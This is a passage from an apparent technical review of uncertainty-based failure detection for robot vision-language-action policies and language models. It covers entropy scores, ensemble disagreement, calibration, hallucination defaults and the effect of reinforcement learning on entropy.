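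Because entropy mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, the paper instead proposes measuring how much two separately trained copies of the policy disagree. Both copies predict velocities at the same points along a path from noise to movement, and the score grows with the squared difference between their predictions. As with the ensemble at the trail fork, two well-trained copies should agree even when several routes are valid. The disagreement score reached an accuracy of 0.72 and rank correlations of 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 54% for FIPER's observation score and 58% for logpZO, which often flagged unfamiliar scenes that the policy could handle. Running the second copy made each decision take 1.53 times as long on the real robot. Comparing velocities at one point on one path, instead of at four points on each of eight paths, cut this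 to 1.19 times and lowered accuracy on the real tasks from 0.73 to 0.70. Replacing the second copy with a randomly perturbed version of the first removed the need to train another model, but it only cut the time to 1.17 times, and accuracy was 0.68.

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, tested the same scores on four vision-language-action (VLA) models, each on two sets of simulated tasks. With thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, action-chunk entropy caught 55% of failures on average, ranging from 25% to 85%. Adding the observation score left the average at 55%. Rao and colleagues replaced FIPER's windows and time-varying thresholds with a running total like the one Nasvytis and colleagues used, so these figures don't directly test FIPER's alarm rule.

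Rao and colleagues objected to time-varying thresholds because, late in a run, these can be calculated from copies of each successful run's final score instead of real data. A successful run ends when the robot completes the task, but a failing run often continues until time runs out. Depending on the combination, 26% to 55% of failing runs lasted longer than any successful run used for calibration. Rao and colleagues instead took the highest running total from each of 50 successful runs and set a single threshold at the 46th lowest of these peaks.

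### Reading uncertainty from the flow field

Sampling many chunks is slow, so some methods examine how the policy generates a single one. If only one movement is possible, the flow field carries every noise sample to it in a straight line at constant speed. If several movements are possible, the velocity at a noisy point is an average over all of them. That average changes as the path approaches one movement, so the path bends.

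Rao and colleagues measure the bending by adding up the changes in velocity between steps and dividing by the average speed. For example, four steps with velocities (3, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 3) contain one change of length 4.24 at a speed of 3, so the score is 1.41. A straight path at constant speed scores zero. The policy already computes these velocities, so the score takes almost no extra computation. It caught 66% of failures on average. Only SAFE, a detector that learns from labelled successes and failures, did better, with 68%. Paths curved in unfamiliar scenes, but also in familiar ones when the policy had to decide whether to close the gripper, so a high score doesn't by itself show that a scene is unfamiliar.

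Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, measure how neighbouring paths converge. Their method, DUAC, stops at a point on the path at flow time τ, which is the s of the earlier formula, and estimates how much the final movement could still vary:

U(τ) = ((1 − τ)²/τ) · (d + (1 − τ) · div v)

Here d is the number of values in the chunk, and div v is the divergence of the flow field. When the divergence is strongly negative, nearby paths converge on one movement and U is small. The formula gives the exact variance if the flow field is learned perfectly. On an unfamiliar input, training has not constrained the field, so the formula gives only the variance implied by the network's own velocities.

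The choice of τ determines how the score treats a fork. In the example below, a movement is a single number, where −1 means left and +1 means right. The table compares a pair of tight clusters at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, to one broad bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. It gives U at the points halfway (τ = 0.5) and nine-tenths of the way (τ = 0.9) from 0 to +1.

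| Possible movements | U at τ = 0.5 | U at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Two tight clusters | 0.42 | 0.0001 |
| One broad spread | 0.20 | 0.012 |

Halfway along, the path could still end in either cluster, so the two-cluster case looks more uncertain than the broad spread. By τ = 0.9 the path is heading to one cluster, and only the spread within that cluster adds to the uncertainty.

Ben-Ami and colleagues tested π0.5, a publicly available VLA model, on LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with shifted object positions. Average uncertainty rose with every increase in the shift, at every flow time they measured. The success rate fell from 99.6% with no shift to 89.8%, 54.7%, 34.0% and 10.2% at shift levels 0.1 to 0.4. The rise in uncertainty was clearest at τ = 0.5, the earliest time tested. By the calculation above, a legitimate fork also scores high at that time, so measuring there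 may produce more false alarms. These uncertainty results are averages over many runs, and they do not report how often the score would have identified an individual failure.

Ben-Ami and colleagues compared DUAC with Adaptive Action Chunking (AAC), which estimates entropy from 20 sampled chunks. At τ = 0.9, DUAC and AAC had an average correlation of 0.88 across chunks over a task, and 0.80 across actions within a chunk. AAC calculates entropy from the covariance of the samples, unlike FIPER, which uses cells. If AAC fitted a single bell curve to the gripper positions in the earlier example, its entropy would be about 0.8 bits higher for the two clusters than for the scattered samples, the reverse of FIPER's ranking.

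The methods did differ when the task was to put two moka pots on a stove, which can be done in either order. AAC's entropy rose well above its level on other tasks, while DUAC's score rose only modestly.

| Method on LIBERO-Pro | Time per decision (ms) | Relative cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, fixed number of actions | 68 | 1.0 | 47.2% |
| DUAC | 204 | 3.0 | 49.2% |
| AAC | 583 | 8.5 | 48.7% |

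DUAC and AAC decide how many actions from a chunk the robot carries out before it takes a new observation. The robot carries out fewer when uncertainty rises sharply within the chunk. Neither method stops the robot or calls a person. At the largest shift, DUAC raised success only from 10.2% to 11.7%, since generating a new chunk sooner does not teach the policy how to handle the new positions.

### Confident mistakes and late alarms

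Scattered samples and curved paths don't reveal mistakes that the policy makes confidently. In one run that Rao and colleagues examined, the robot was supposed to turn off a burner but turned on a different one, and the bending score stayed low throughout. They attribute the error to the part of the model that interprets the instruction, before movement generation begins, and expect that drawing more samples would not have corrected it.

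Some failures also went undetected in tasks that need precision, such as pressing a small microwave button or fitting a lid on a blender. A tiny error was enough to make the robot fail, but it changed the path too little to stand out from ordinary variation.

An alarm can also come after something has gone wrong. In another run, a pitcher slipped from the gripper at about the 21st chunk. The score, which had been low, then rose sharply, and the alarm sounded several chunks later. Some successful runs also triggered alarms because the robot dropped or lost sight of an object before recovering. The simulator records only the final outcome, so these count as false alarms, although a person watching the robot might have wanted to know about the problem.

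## Vision-language-action models that output actions as tokens

Some vision-language-action (VLA) models choose each movement from a fixed list of options, much as a language model chooses its next word. They compute an explicit probability for every option, unlike policies that generate movements from noise. Simple averages of the uncertainty in these probabilities have predicted failure no better than chance on long tasks. Scores that focus on short stretches of a task, or that developers fit to recorded successes and failures, have done much better.

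### Movements as tokens

OpenVLA, a publicly available VLA model, describes each small movement with seven numbers. Three specify how far the gripper shifts, three specify how it rotates, and one specifies whether it opens or closes. The model divides the range of each number into 256 bins and treats each bin as a token, so a movement is a string of seven tokens. For each number, softmax gives a probability for every bin, and the robot uses the value of the most probable bin.

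The entropy of a distribution over action bins does not depend on the distance between the bins. If the bins evenly cover a range from −1 to 1, each is about 0.008 wide, so two neighbouring bins produce almost the same movement. An even split between them still has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the same as an even split between moving fully left and fully right.

The seven numbers also have different maximum entropies. The maximum is ln 256 ≈ 5.55 nats for a shift or rotation, but only 0.69 nats for a gripper that is always either open or closed. The gripper therefore adds at most 0.10 nats to an equal average over the seven numbers, even though closing it at the wrong moment can ruin the task.

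In other models, the tokens don't correspond to single numbers. UniVLA chooses four tokens from a set of 16 and decodes them together into a movement. π0-FAST and NORA compress a whole sequence of movements into tokens. These models still output a probability for each token, but a developer can't trace a low probability to a particular part of the movement.

### Token scores and a detector that uses internal features

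*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of combining token probabilities into one score. Let pᵢ be the probability of the selected token i, Hᵢ the entropy of the distribution it came from, and m the number of tokens.

- Maximum negative log-probability: maxᵢ(−ln pᵢ)
- Average negative log-probability: −(1/m) Σᵢ ln pᵢ
- Maximum entropy: maxᵢ Hᵢ
- Average entropy: (1/m) Σᵢ Hᵢ

Suppose six tokens each have a probability of 0.95 and the seventh has 0.20. The maximum negative log-probability is 1.61, which comes from the seventh token. The average is 0.27, the same as if all seven tokens had a probability of 0.76.

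They compared these scores with their own detector, SAFE, a small network that reads the VLA model's last-layer features and outputs a failure score. It learns from whole runs labelled as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. One version, SAFE-MLP, scores each step separately and adds up the results, while SAFE-LSTM has a memory of earlier steps.

The simulated tests included LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks in which OpenVLA succeeded in 54% of runs and π0-FAST in 60%. A real robot arm controlled by π0-FAST attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and the researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each. They withheld three tasks at a time from the detector's training, then tested it on those tasks. The table gives AUROCs for telling failed runs from successful ones on the withheld tasks.

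| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum negative log-probability | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Average negative log-probability | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Average entropy | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Distance to nearest stored features | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

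Average entropy was the weakest score overall, and no token score did much better than chance with OpenVLA or on the real arm. The higher figures for π0-FAST in simulation are unreliable because the AUROC for maximum entropy had a standard deviation of 0.20 across three choices of withheld tasks. The distance score in the table also uses labelled runs, comparing the distance to features stored from successful runs with the distance to those from failed runs. It came close to SAFE without training a network.

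Failed runs last longer than successful ones in LIBERO, so a detector that only counted steps would look perfect. Gu and colleagues therefore scored all runs of a task at the length of its shortest run.

Entropy seems to discard useful information because it ignores how far apart the possible actions are. When the researchers sampled ten actions from OpenVLA at each step, the variance of the samples had an AUROC of 0.65 on withheld tasks, compared with 0.50 to 0.54 for the token scores, which come from the same probabilities. The gripper's variance alone scored 0.64, so most of the useful information seems to concern when to open or close it.

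The models tested on LIBERO had been fine-tuned on that benchmark, so the tasks withheld from the detector were not necessarily new to the policy. The LIBERO results therefore mostly concern failures in familiar settings. The real-arm experiments test extrapolation more closely, because π0-FAST had not been fine-tuned on their 13 tasks. In these experiments, SAFE-MLP's AUROC fell from 0.87 on tasks it was trained on to 0.64 on withheld ones.

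In one simulated experiment with π0-FAST, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, well before a person watching the recordings would have stepped in. Alarms this early can only reflect the task and the starting scene, since the robot has barely moved. Gu and colleagues used conformal prediction on successful runs of the detector's training tasks to set the alarm thresholds. On withheld tasks, the false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit in two of the five combinations of model and benchmark and exceeded it in the other three.

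### Training on outcomes instead of averaging

Token scores may do poorly because the action probabilities contain little information about failure, or because a fixed formula extracts that information badly. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, tested this by training a small recurrent network to predict success from the probabilities alone. The table gives AUROCs on tasks withheld from training, with the better of the two SAFE versions for comparison.

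| Policy and benchmark | Average entropy | Network reading the probabilities | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

In simulation, the probabilities were about as informative as the internal features that SAFE uses, but on real robot arms the internal features were clearly more informative. Danesh and colleagues found something similar to the simulation result in their robot tasks, where a trained policy that used an action distribution outperformed any threshold on the distribution's entropy.

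The network learns by temporal-difference training, a method from reinforcement learning. Let f(hₜ) be the predicted chance of success after step t, and y the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The loss is

(f(hₜ) − f(hₜ₊₁))² before the last step, and (f(h_T) − y)² at the last step T

Suppose the predictions of success during a failed run are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. Ordinary training would push all three towards 0. Temporal-difference training pushes 0.6 towards 0.7, 0.7 towards 0.3, and only the last prediction towards 0, so a later mistake does less to lower the predictions for a promising start. Compared with ordinary training, it raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.70 for UniVLA but left it at about 0.72 to 0.73 for OpenVLA.

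Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also explain why even a perfect imitator's probabilities may not predict success. In their example, demonstrators make two decisions. They always get the first one right, which guarantees success, and they choose at random in the second because it makes no difference. A policy that copies them exactly always succeeds, yet it gives its second action a probability of only 0.5. The same could happen if demonstrators open and close an empty gripper at random while moving the arm. A detector needs data on outcomes to learn to ignore that uncertainty.

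These methods need recorded failures. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) object that failures can be expensive and unsafe to collect, and that the recordings may not include the kinds that occur in new conditions.

### Whether confidence matches success

If a model's confidence is 80% in each of 100 runs, the robot should succeed in about 80 of them. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this for four token-based models. For each run, they averaged the probabilities of the tokens selected before the robot's first movement to get one confidence value. They sorted 500 runs by confidence into 12 equal groups and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate. The average gap between the two is the expected calibration error.

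| LIBERO task set | OpenVLA success | OpenVLA error | UniVLA success | UniVLA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 96.2% | 0.082 |
| Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 97.2% | 0.162 |
| Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 95.8% | 0.116 |
| LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 93.2% | 0.134 |

OpenVLA's confidence matched its success rate fairly well on tasks it usually completed, but was off by an average of 38 percentage points on LIBERO-10. UniVLA succeeded more often but was not consistently better calibrated. It succeeded 97.2% of the time on the Spatial tasks, so it could have been overconfident there by at most 2.8 points on average and must have been mainly underconfident.

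A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't identify the runs that will fail. A model that gave every run a confidence of 0.88 would be perfectly calibrated on tasks with an 88% success rate, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Zollo and Zemel checked for this by replacing each run's confidence with the average for that model and task set. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, generally changed little, so the differences in confidence between runs added little to the forecast.

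Confidence became more useful once the robot had started moving. For OpenVLA, calibration improved until about halfway through the task, which was also roughly when confidence differed most between successful and failed runs. Calibration then levelled off or worsened. Zollo and Zemel point out that confidence in the next movement can be high even after a mistake has made success impossible. The average confidence over all steps so far distinguished failed runs from successful ones better as the task went on, but it was far too high for the failed runs.

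A robot could stop when its confidence falls below a threshold that depends on the stage of the task. Zollo and Zemel give the example of a robot that had to put a wine bottle on a rack. They set the threshold at each stage to the confidence that 10% of runs fell below, and the robot would stop only if it was also close to an object. In one run, confidence fell sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, before the robot knocked the bottle over, so this rule could have stopped it in time. In another run, confidence dipped below the threshold during a successful grasp. Zollo and Zemel present these runs as illustrations, not as a test of the rule. They also measured progress after each run had ended, whereas a deployed robot would have to estimate it during the run.

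They tested two corrections. One, a prompt ensemble, rewords the instruction 20 times, for example by replacing "pick up" with "grasp", and averages the resulting confidence values. The robot still acts on the original wording. For OpenVLA, this lowered the calibration error from 0.088 to 0.053 on Spatial, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. For the other three models, tested on Spatial, the error changed by less than 0.01.

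Rewording an instruction also often changed OpenVLA's actions. Depending on the task set, only 10% to 43% of the rewordings produced exactly the same first shift and rotation as the original instruction, although most differences were small. The gripper command matched more than 99% of the time.

The other correction, action-wise Platt scaling, converts each of the seven confidence values c into σ(αc + β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), before averaging them. The developer uses runs with known outcomes to fit α and β separately for each number. Separate fits make sense because calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between the seven numbers. In some cases, they lowered the error by almost 20% compared with fitting one curve to the overall confidence.

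All these tests used simulated tasks that largely resembled the fine-tuning data, so they do not show whether confidence would stay calibrated in an unfamiliar scene.

### Short spells of uncertainty in long tasks

Averaging entropy over a long task can hide a brief spike in uncertainty. Suppose a failed run of 500 steps has an entropy of 2 nats during a critical 20-step stretch and 0.3 during the rest. Its average is 0.37, so a successful run with a steady entropy of 0.4 would rank as more likely to have failed. If the score is instead the highest average over any 50 consecutive steps, the failed run scores 0.98 and the successful one 0.4.

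In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this problem the averaging trap. They tested the windowed score and two refinements of it on OpenVLA. The first refinement gives an entropy value a weight of 0.9 if that part of the movement has just reversed direction and 0.1 otherwise, on the theory that a shaking arm is about to fail. The second uses runs with known outcomes to fit a separate weight for each of the seven numbers. The table gives AUROCs for predicting failure.

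| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy over the whole run | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Highest average over 70 steps | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Highest average over 60 steps, reversals weighted | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| Same approach with fitted settings and weights | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

Most of the gain came from the window, whose length matters because successful runs also contain brief, harmless spikes in uncertainty. Scores based on the single highest value or the top 5% of values did worse than the plain average. On LIBERO-10, windows of 50 to 90 steps, or about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, worked best. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is roughly how long one basic action takes.

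Some of the gain may also come from run length. Failed LIBERO runs last longer, so they contain more windows and more chances for a high maximum. Gu and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing runs at equal length, but Tang and colleagues do not report doing so.

The fitted weights only partly support the theory behind the refinements. The gripper received the largest permitted weight on all four task sets, which helps to offset its small range of entropy. But on Object and Goal, fitting gave reversals a weight of 0.05 and steady movements 0.95, the opposite of what the theory about shaking predicts. The settings transferred fairly well between task sets, and those fitted on Spatial alone scored 0.780 on Object, 0.819 on Goal and 0.715 on LIBERO-10.

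Plain average entropy worked well on the Spatial tasks, where the robot has to find a black bowl in a described position and put it on a plate. With a threshold chosen on separate runs, it correctly classified 89% of runs as successes or failures, compared with about 80% for always predicting success. The tasks' short length can't fully explain this, since the Object tasks also consist of moving one item to one place, and average entropy scored only 0.542 there. Tang and colleagues suggest that uncertainty in the Spatial tasks is concentrated at the points where the model has to work out which position the instruction means. If so, entropy worked because it measured uncertainty about a choice that determined whether the run succeeded.

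### Ambiguity in the demonstrations or missing knowledge

Even a well-chosen window only summarises the probabilities of one fixed model, and on familiar inputs these mainly reflect how consistent the demonstrators were, as at the trail fork. Lee and Har raise a similar objection to sampling several actions from one model. Much as the earlier formula splits an ensemble's entropy, they split the variance of an action a, given uncertain model weights θ, into an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

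Var(a) = E_θ[Var(a | θ)] + Var_θ(E[a | θ])

A single model can give only the spread of its own actions. By this argument, detecting unfamiliar scenes requires measuring how much plausible versions of the model disagree.

Keller and colleagues largely agree, but add that a single model's entropy can still correlate with how well the training data cover a situation, perhaps through drift towards the average answer. They also caution that separately trained networks often converge on similar functions, and that their disagreement can follow noise in the data more closely than gaps in it, so disagreement is not a pure measure of missing knowledge either.

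Training several large VLA models is expensive, so Lee and Har make altered copies of one. They change selected weight matrices W₀ by adding a small random matrix:

W = W₀ + (σ/√d) · ABᵀ

A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers, d is the number of inputs to the layer, and σ sets the size of the change. The narrow matrices need far fewer random numbers than a full matrix. The original model and four altered copies each predict a movement from the same observation and starting noise. The robot always follows the original model. The failure score is the variance between the predictions, averaged over the last five decisions.

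Lee and Har tested this on π0.5 in LIBERO-PRO, with changes to object positions, surroundings or object appearance. Across 6,000 runs, their method had the highest average AUROC of the five they compared. The table gives the results for three sets of tasks with changed object positions. The novelty score is random network distillation, which Römer and colleagues also used in FIPER.

| Task set with changed positions | Success rate | Altered copies | Sampled actions, one model | Action-chunk entropy | Novelty score |
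|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 43.8% | 0.961 | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.815 |
| Goal | 32.8% | 0.891 | 0.848 | 0.885 | 0.859 |
| Object | 21.0% | 0.640 | 0.484 | 0.428 | 0.604 |

The Object results support the objection, because the model's sampled actions were no more varied in failed runs than in successful ones. The altered copies detected only a little of what sampling missed. On the Spatial tasks, however, sampling from the single model worked almost as well as using the altered copies. The spread of one model's actions can evidently rise in unfamiliar scenes too, so it does not only reflect the demonstrators' inconsistency.

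The altered copies are also only a rough substitute for the plausible models in the formula, because Lee and Har change the weights at random without checking whether the altered weights still fit the training data. The score therefore measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the weights, which may differ from how poorly training has constrained the output. Separately trained copies may work better, as they did by a small margin in the earlier tests on flow-matching policies.

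Keller and colleagues avoid the problem of demonstrator inconsistency by leaving actions out of the calculation. In full, their feature-distance score for an observation with features z, given the features Z of the training observations, is

u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

Here k is the similarity defined earlier, K holds its values for all pairs of training observations, and λ is a small constant. With a single training observation, the formula reduces to 1 − k²/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.001, the score is 0.001 at the training observation, 0.63 at a distance of one length scale ℓ from it, and 0.98 at a distance of 2ℓ. If demonstrators turned left and right equally often at a fork, the score there would still be low, because the training data includes observations of the fork.

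To test whether the score identifies situations where help is useful, they handed the most uncertain situations to a stronger policy and measured how much the success rate rose. Handing over brings no expected gain where chance affects both policies equally, so detecting randomness alone would raise the success rate little. On LIBERO-10, the score did as well as or better than disagreement between two separately trained policies, although random variation between runs made it hard to rank situations within one task.

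They therefore repeated the test with altered inputs and a stronger policy that had trained on such alterations. In this test, a version of the score based on features close to the action output was better than ensemble disagreement for selecting situations to hand over. Other versions could detect unfamiliar combinations of individually familiar inputs, which checking each sensor's range separately would miss.

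Neither study included token entropy, because π0.5 and SmolVLA generate continuous movements. A direct test of the objection would compare OpenVLA's windowed token entropy with disagreement between altered copies of OpenVLA, in scenes outside the model's training data.

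## Language models: default answers on unfamiliar questions and the effect of reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural policy whose actions are tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, adds one token and repeats the process. As with VLA models that output action tokens, computing the entropy of each choice takes almost no extra computation, but the entropy is hard to interpret because a flat distribution may reflect only a choice of wording. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer, its training determines whether it spreads probability over many guesses or concentrates it on one sentence. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason and to act as agents, usually concentrates the probabilities further.

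### One answer in many wordings

Entropy computed over exact wordings can be the same whether a language model rephrases one answer or gives different answers. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and it answers "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times and "The capital is Canberra" three times. Counting each wording as a separate option gives an entropy of 1.09 nats. The entropy is also 1.09 nats if the model answers "Canberra" four times, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" three times. KnowNo avoids this problem by labeling each candidate action with a single letter, but most questions don't come with a list of options.

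Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. With P(c) as the total probability of all answers with meaning c, the measure is

−Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

Semantic entropy is zero for the three wordings of "Canberra" and 1.09 nats for the three cities. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) and found that it predicted whether an answer was correct better than comparable measures did. A later paper in *Nature* used it to detect hallucinations, which are false but plausible answers.

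Semantic entropy detects only disagreement between samples, so it is zero when a model has learned a false answer and repeats it in every sample. The method also needs several complete answers to each question, which takes a lot of compute for an agent that makes hundreds of decisions.

Researchers now use semantic entropy in training as well as detection. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) combines it with token entropy, and other methods compute a training signal from the semantic entropy of a group of answers. Such training could make semantic entropy a less reliable warning, because a model rewarded for consistent answers may learn to give the same wrong answer each time.

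One approach that takes less compute still uses token entropy but examines how it changes over an answer. *EDIS* (2026) treats the entropies of successive tokens as a sequence (H₁, H₂, …, H_T) and finds patterns that distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning. Averaging over the whole answer can hide these patterns, just as averaging over a long robot task can hide a brief spike in uncertainty.

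### The default answer to an unfamiliar question

Developers first train a language model on a broad collection of text, then fine-tune it on examples of a particular task. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied questions that look like the fine-tuning examples but require knowledge the original model lacks. They hypothesized that the model learns one general response to such questions during fine-tuning and later gives that response to new ones.

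When the original model already links a question to its answer, fine-tuning can easily strengthen that link. When there is no such link, the model can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer unfamiliar questions usually receive. The best response that ignores the question is

P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum includes only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, and sᵢ is the target answer or the reward function for example i. This is the optimal constant solution (OCS) for those examples. In the earlier study of image classifiers, where the networks had no separate pretraining stage, the average covered the whole training set.

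To test the hypothesis, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, and changed only the training targets of the unfamiliar examples. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. They measured how unfamiliar a TriviaQA question was by sampling 12 answers from the original model and counting the wrong ones. For MMLU, their measure was the original model's loss on the correct letter.

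| Targets for unfamiliar examples | Default answer | Entropy of the default (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Letters A to D, equally often | Even spread over four letters | 1.39 |
| Only B and C, equally often | Even split between B and C | 0.69 |
| Always "I don't know" | "I don't know" | 0 |

As the test questions became less familiar, the models' answers moved towards these defaults. The entropies in the last column follow from the defaults, so a check for high entropy could respond differently to equally unfamiliar questions, depending on how the developer labelled a subset of the training data. The low entropy in the last row is harmless because the model answers that it doesn't know.

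A control experiment on TriviaQA showed that it mattered which questions had the "I don't know" labels. One model received as many of these labels as the model in the last row, but on randomly chosen questions. It said "I don't know" about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning. The reward was +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess on a four-option question scores 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average. When the reward for abstaining was also −3, guessing was the better default, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When the reward for abstaining was 0, the model increasingly abstained.

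A model that guesses by default on unfamiliar questions can still have low output entropy. If the correct letters are evenly spread, always answering A earns −1.75 on average, the same as picking a letter at random. Unlike the cross-entropy loss, the reward therefore doesn't train the model to spread its probability across the letters.

Kang and colleagues also trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. The reward model came to score unfamiliar answers as correct if all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, and as wrong if they were all wrong. Both defaults are confident, but scoring unfamiliar answers as correct is more dangerous because it rewards invented facts.

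They used this finding to train a "conservative" reward model on answers from Llama 2 itself. Llama 2's answers on topics it doesn't know are mostly wrong, so the unfamiliar examples mostly received low scores. A standard reward model, trained on answers from the larger GPT-3.5, scored unfamiliar answers far too high. The table shows the average share of true facts in longer texts, as judged by an automated fact checker.

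| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

One strength of the evidence for the hypothesis is that the supervised models differed only in their targets. But the MMLU plots show average probabilities, which can hide confident individual guesses, as with the rotated digits. The experiments also used models fine-tuned for a single task. Kang and colleagues note that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

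### Why reinforcement learning lowers entropy

Developers often train a model to reason by letting it attempt problems whose answers a program can check. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to each problem. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the tokens in the others.

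Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that token entropy fell sharply early in such training. They studied eleven models from four families. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The results fitted the curve

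R = −a exp(H) + b

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. At an entropy of 0.69 the model scores 0.40, and at 0.10 it scores 0.58. Once entropy reaches zero, performance can rise no further than b − a = 0.60. On this account, the model trades entropy for performance until it has none left.

The explanation uses the advantage A(s,a), which measures how much better an action turns out than the policy's average in that situation. For a small update of size η,

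change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov(ln π(a|s), A(s,a))

The covariance is positive when the more probable actions also have higher advantages. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and advantages of 0.25 and −1. The covariance is 0.28, so an update with η = 0.1 lowers the entropy from 0.50 to about 0.47 nats. If the advantages are instead −0.25 and 1, the less probable token is better and entropy rises by about the same amount. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that their estimate of entropy change is distorted because it treats different states as equivalent.

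Some of the loss comes from clipping. GRPO usually stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by about 20% in one round. A token at 0.01 can then rise only to about 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, this upper limit lowers entropy even when rewards are random, so a model can become more certain when there is nothing to learn. The limit on decreases raises entropy.

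### The entropy floor in supervised training

A supervised model that minimises cross-entropy loss on varied demonstrations ends up with the same entropy as the demonstrations. Maximising reward doesn't require any entropy, because a policy can get the maximum by always choosing one successful action.

*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in agents that operate desktop software with a mouse and keyboard. All the agents started from the same model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. One was trained by reinforcement learning, and another by supervised learning on successful runs found through a search. The researchers sampled eight actions in each of 54 situations and grouped similar actions, such as clicks in nearly the same place.

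| Agent | Action entropy (bits) | Effective number of actions | Tasks solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.282 | 2.43 | 22.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.887 | 1.85 | 26.7% |
| After supervised training | 1.640 | 3.12 | 30.3% |

These figures agree with the theory, but the search made the training data unusually varied. At each branching point, the search could keep up to three different actions that later led to success. The supervised agent's entropy is therefore higher partly because a task can be done in several valid ways, like the two branches at the drone's fork.

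Supervised training on less varied data can leave entropy low. *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) compared models that entered GRPO after supervised training with models that entered after distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs. The distilled models began with about five to eight times the entropy and still had more after roughly 675 steps. An entropy value that is unusually high for one model may therefore be normal for another.

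### Studies that disagree about entropy and performance

Later experiments suggest that performance can improve without a loss of entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near that level. Accuracy on competition problems kept rising and surpassed that of a model trained without the bonus.

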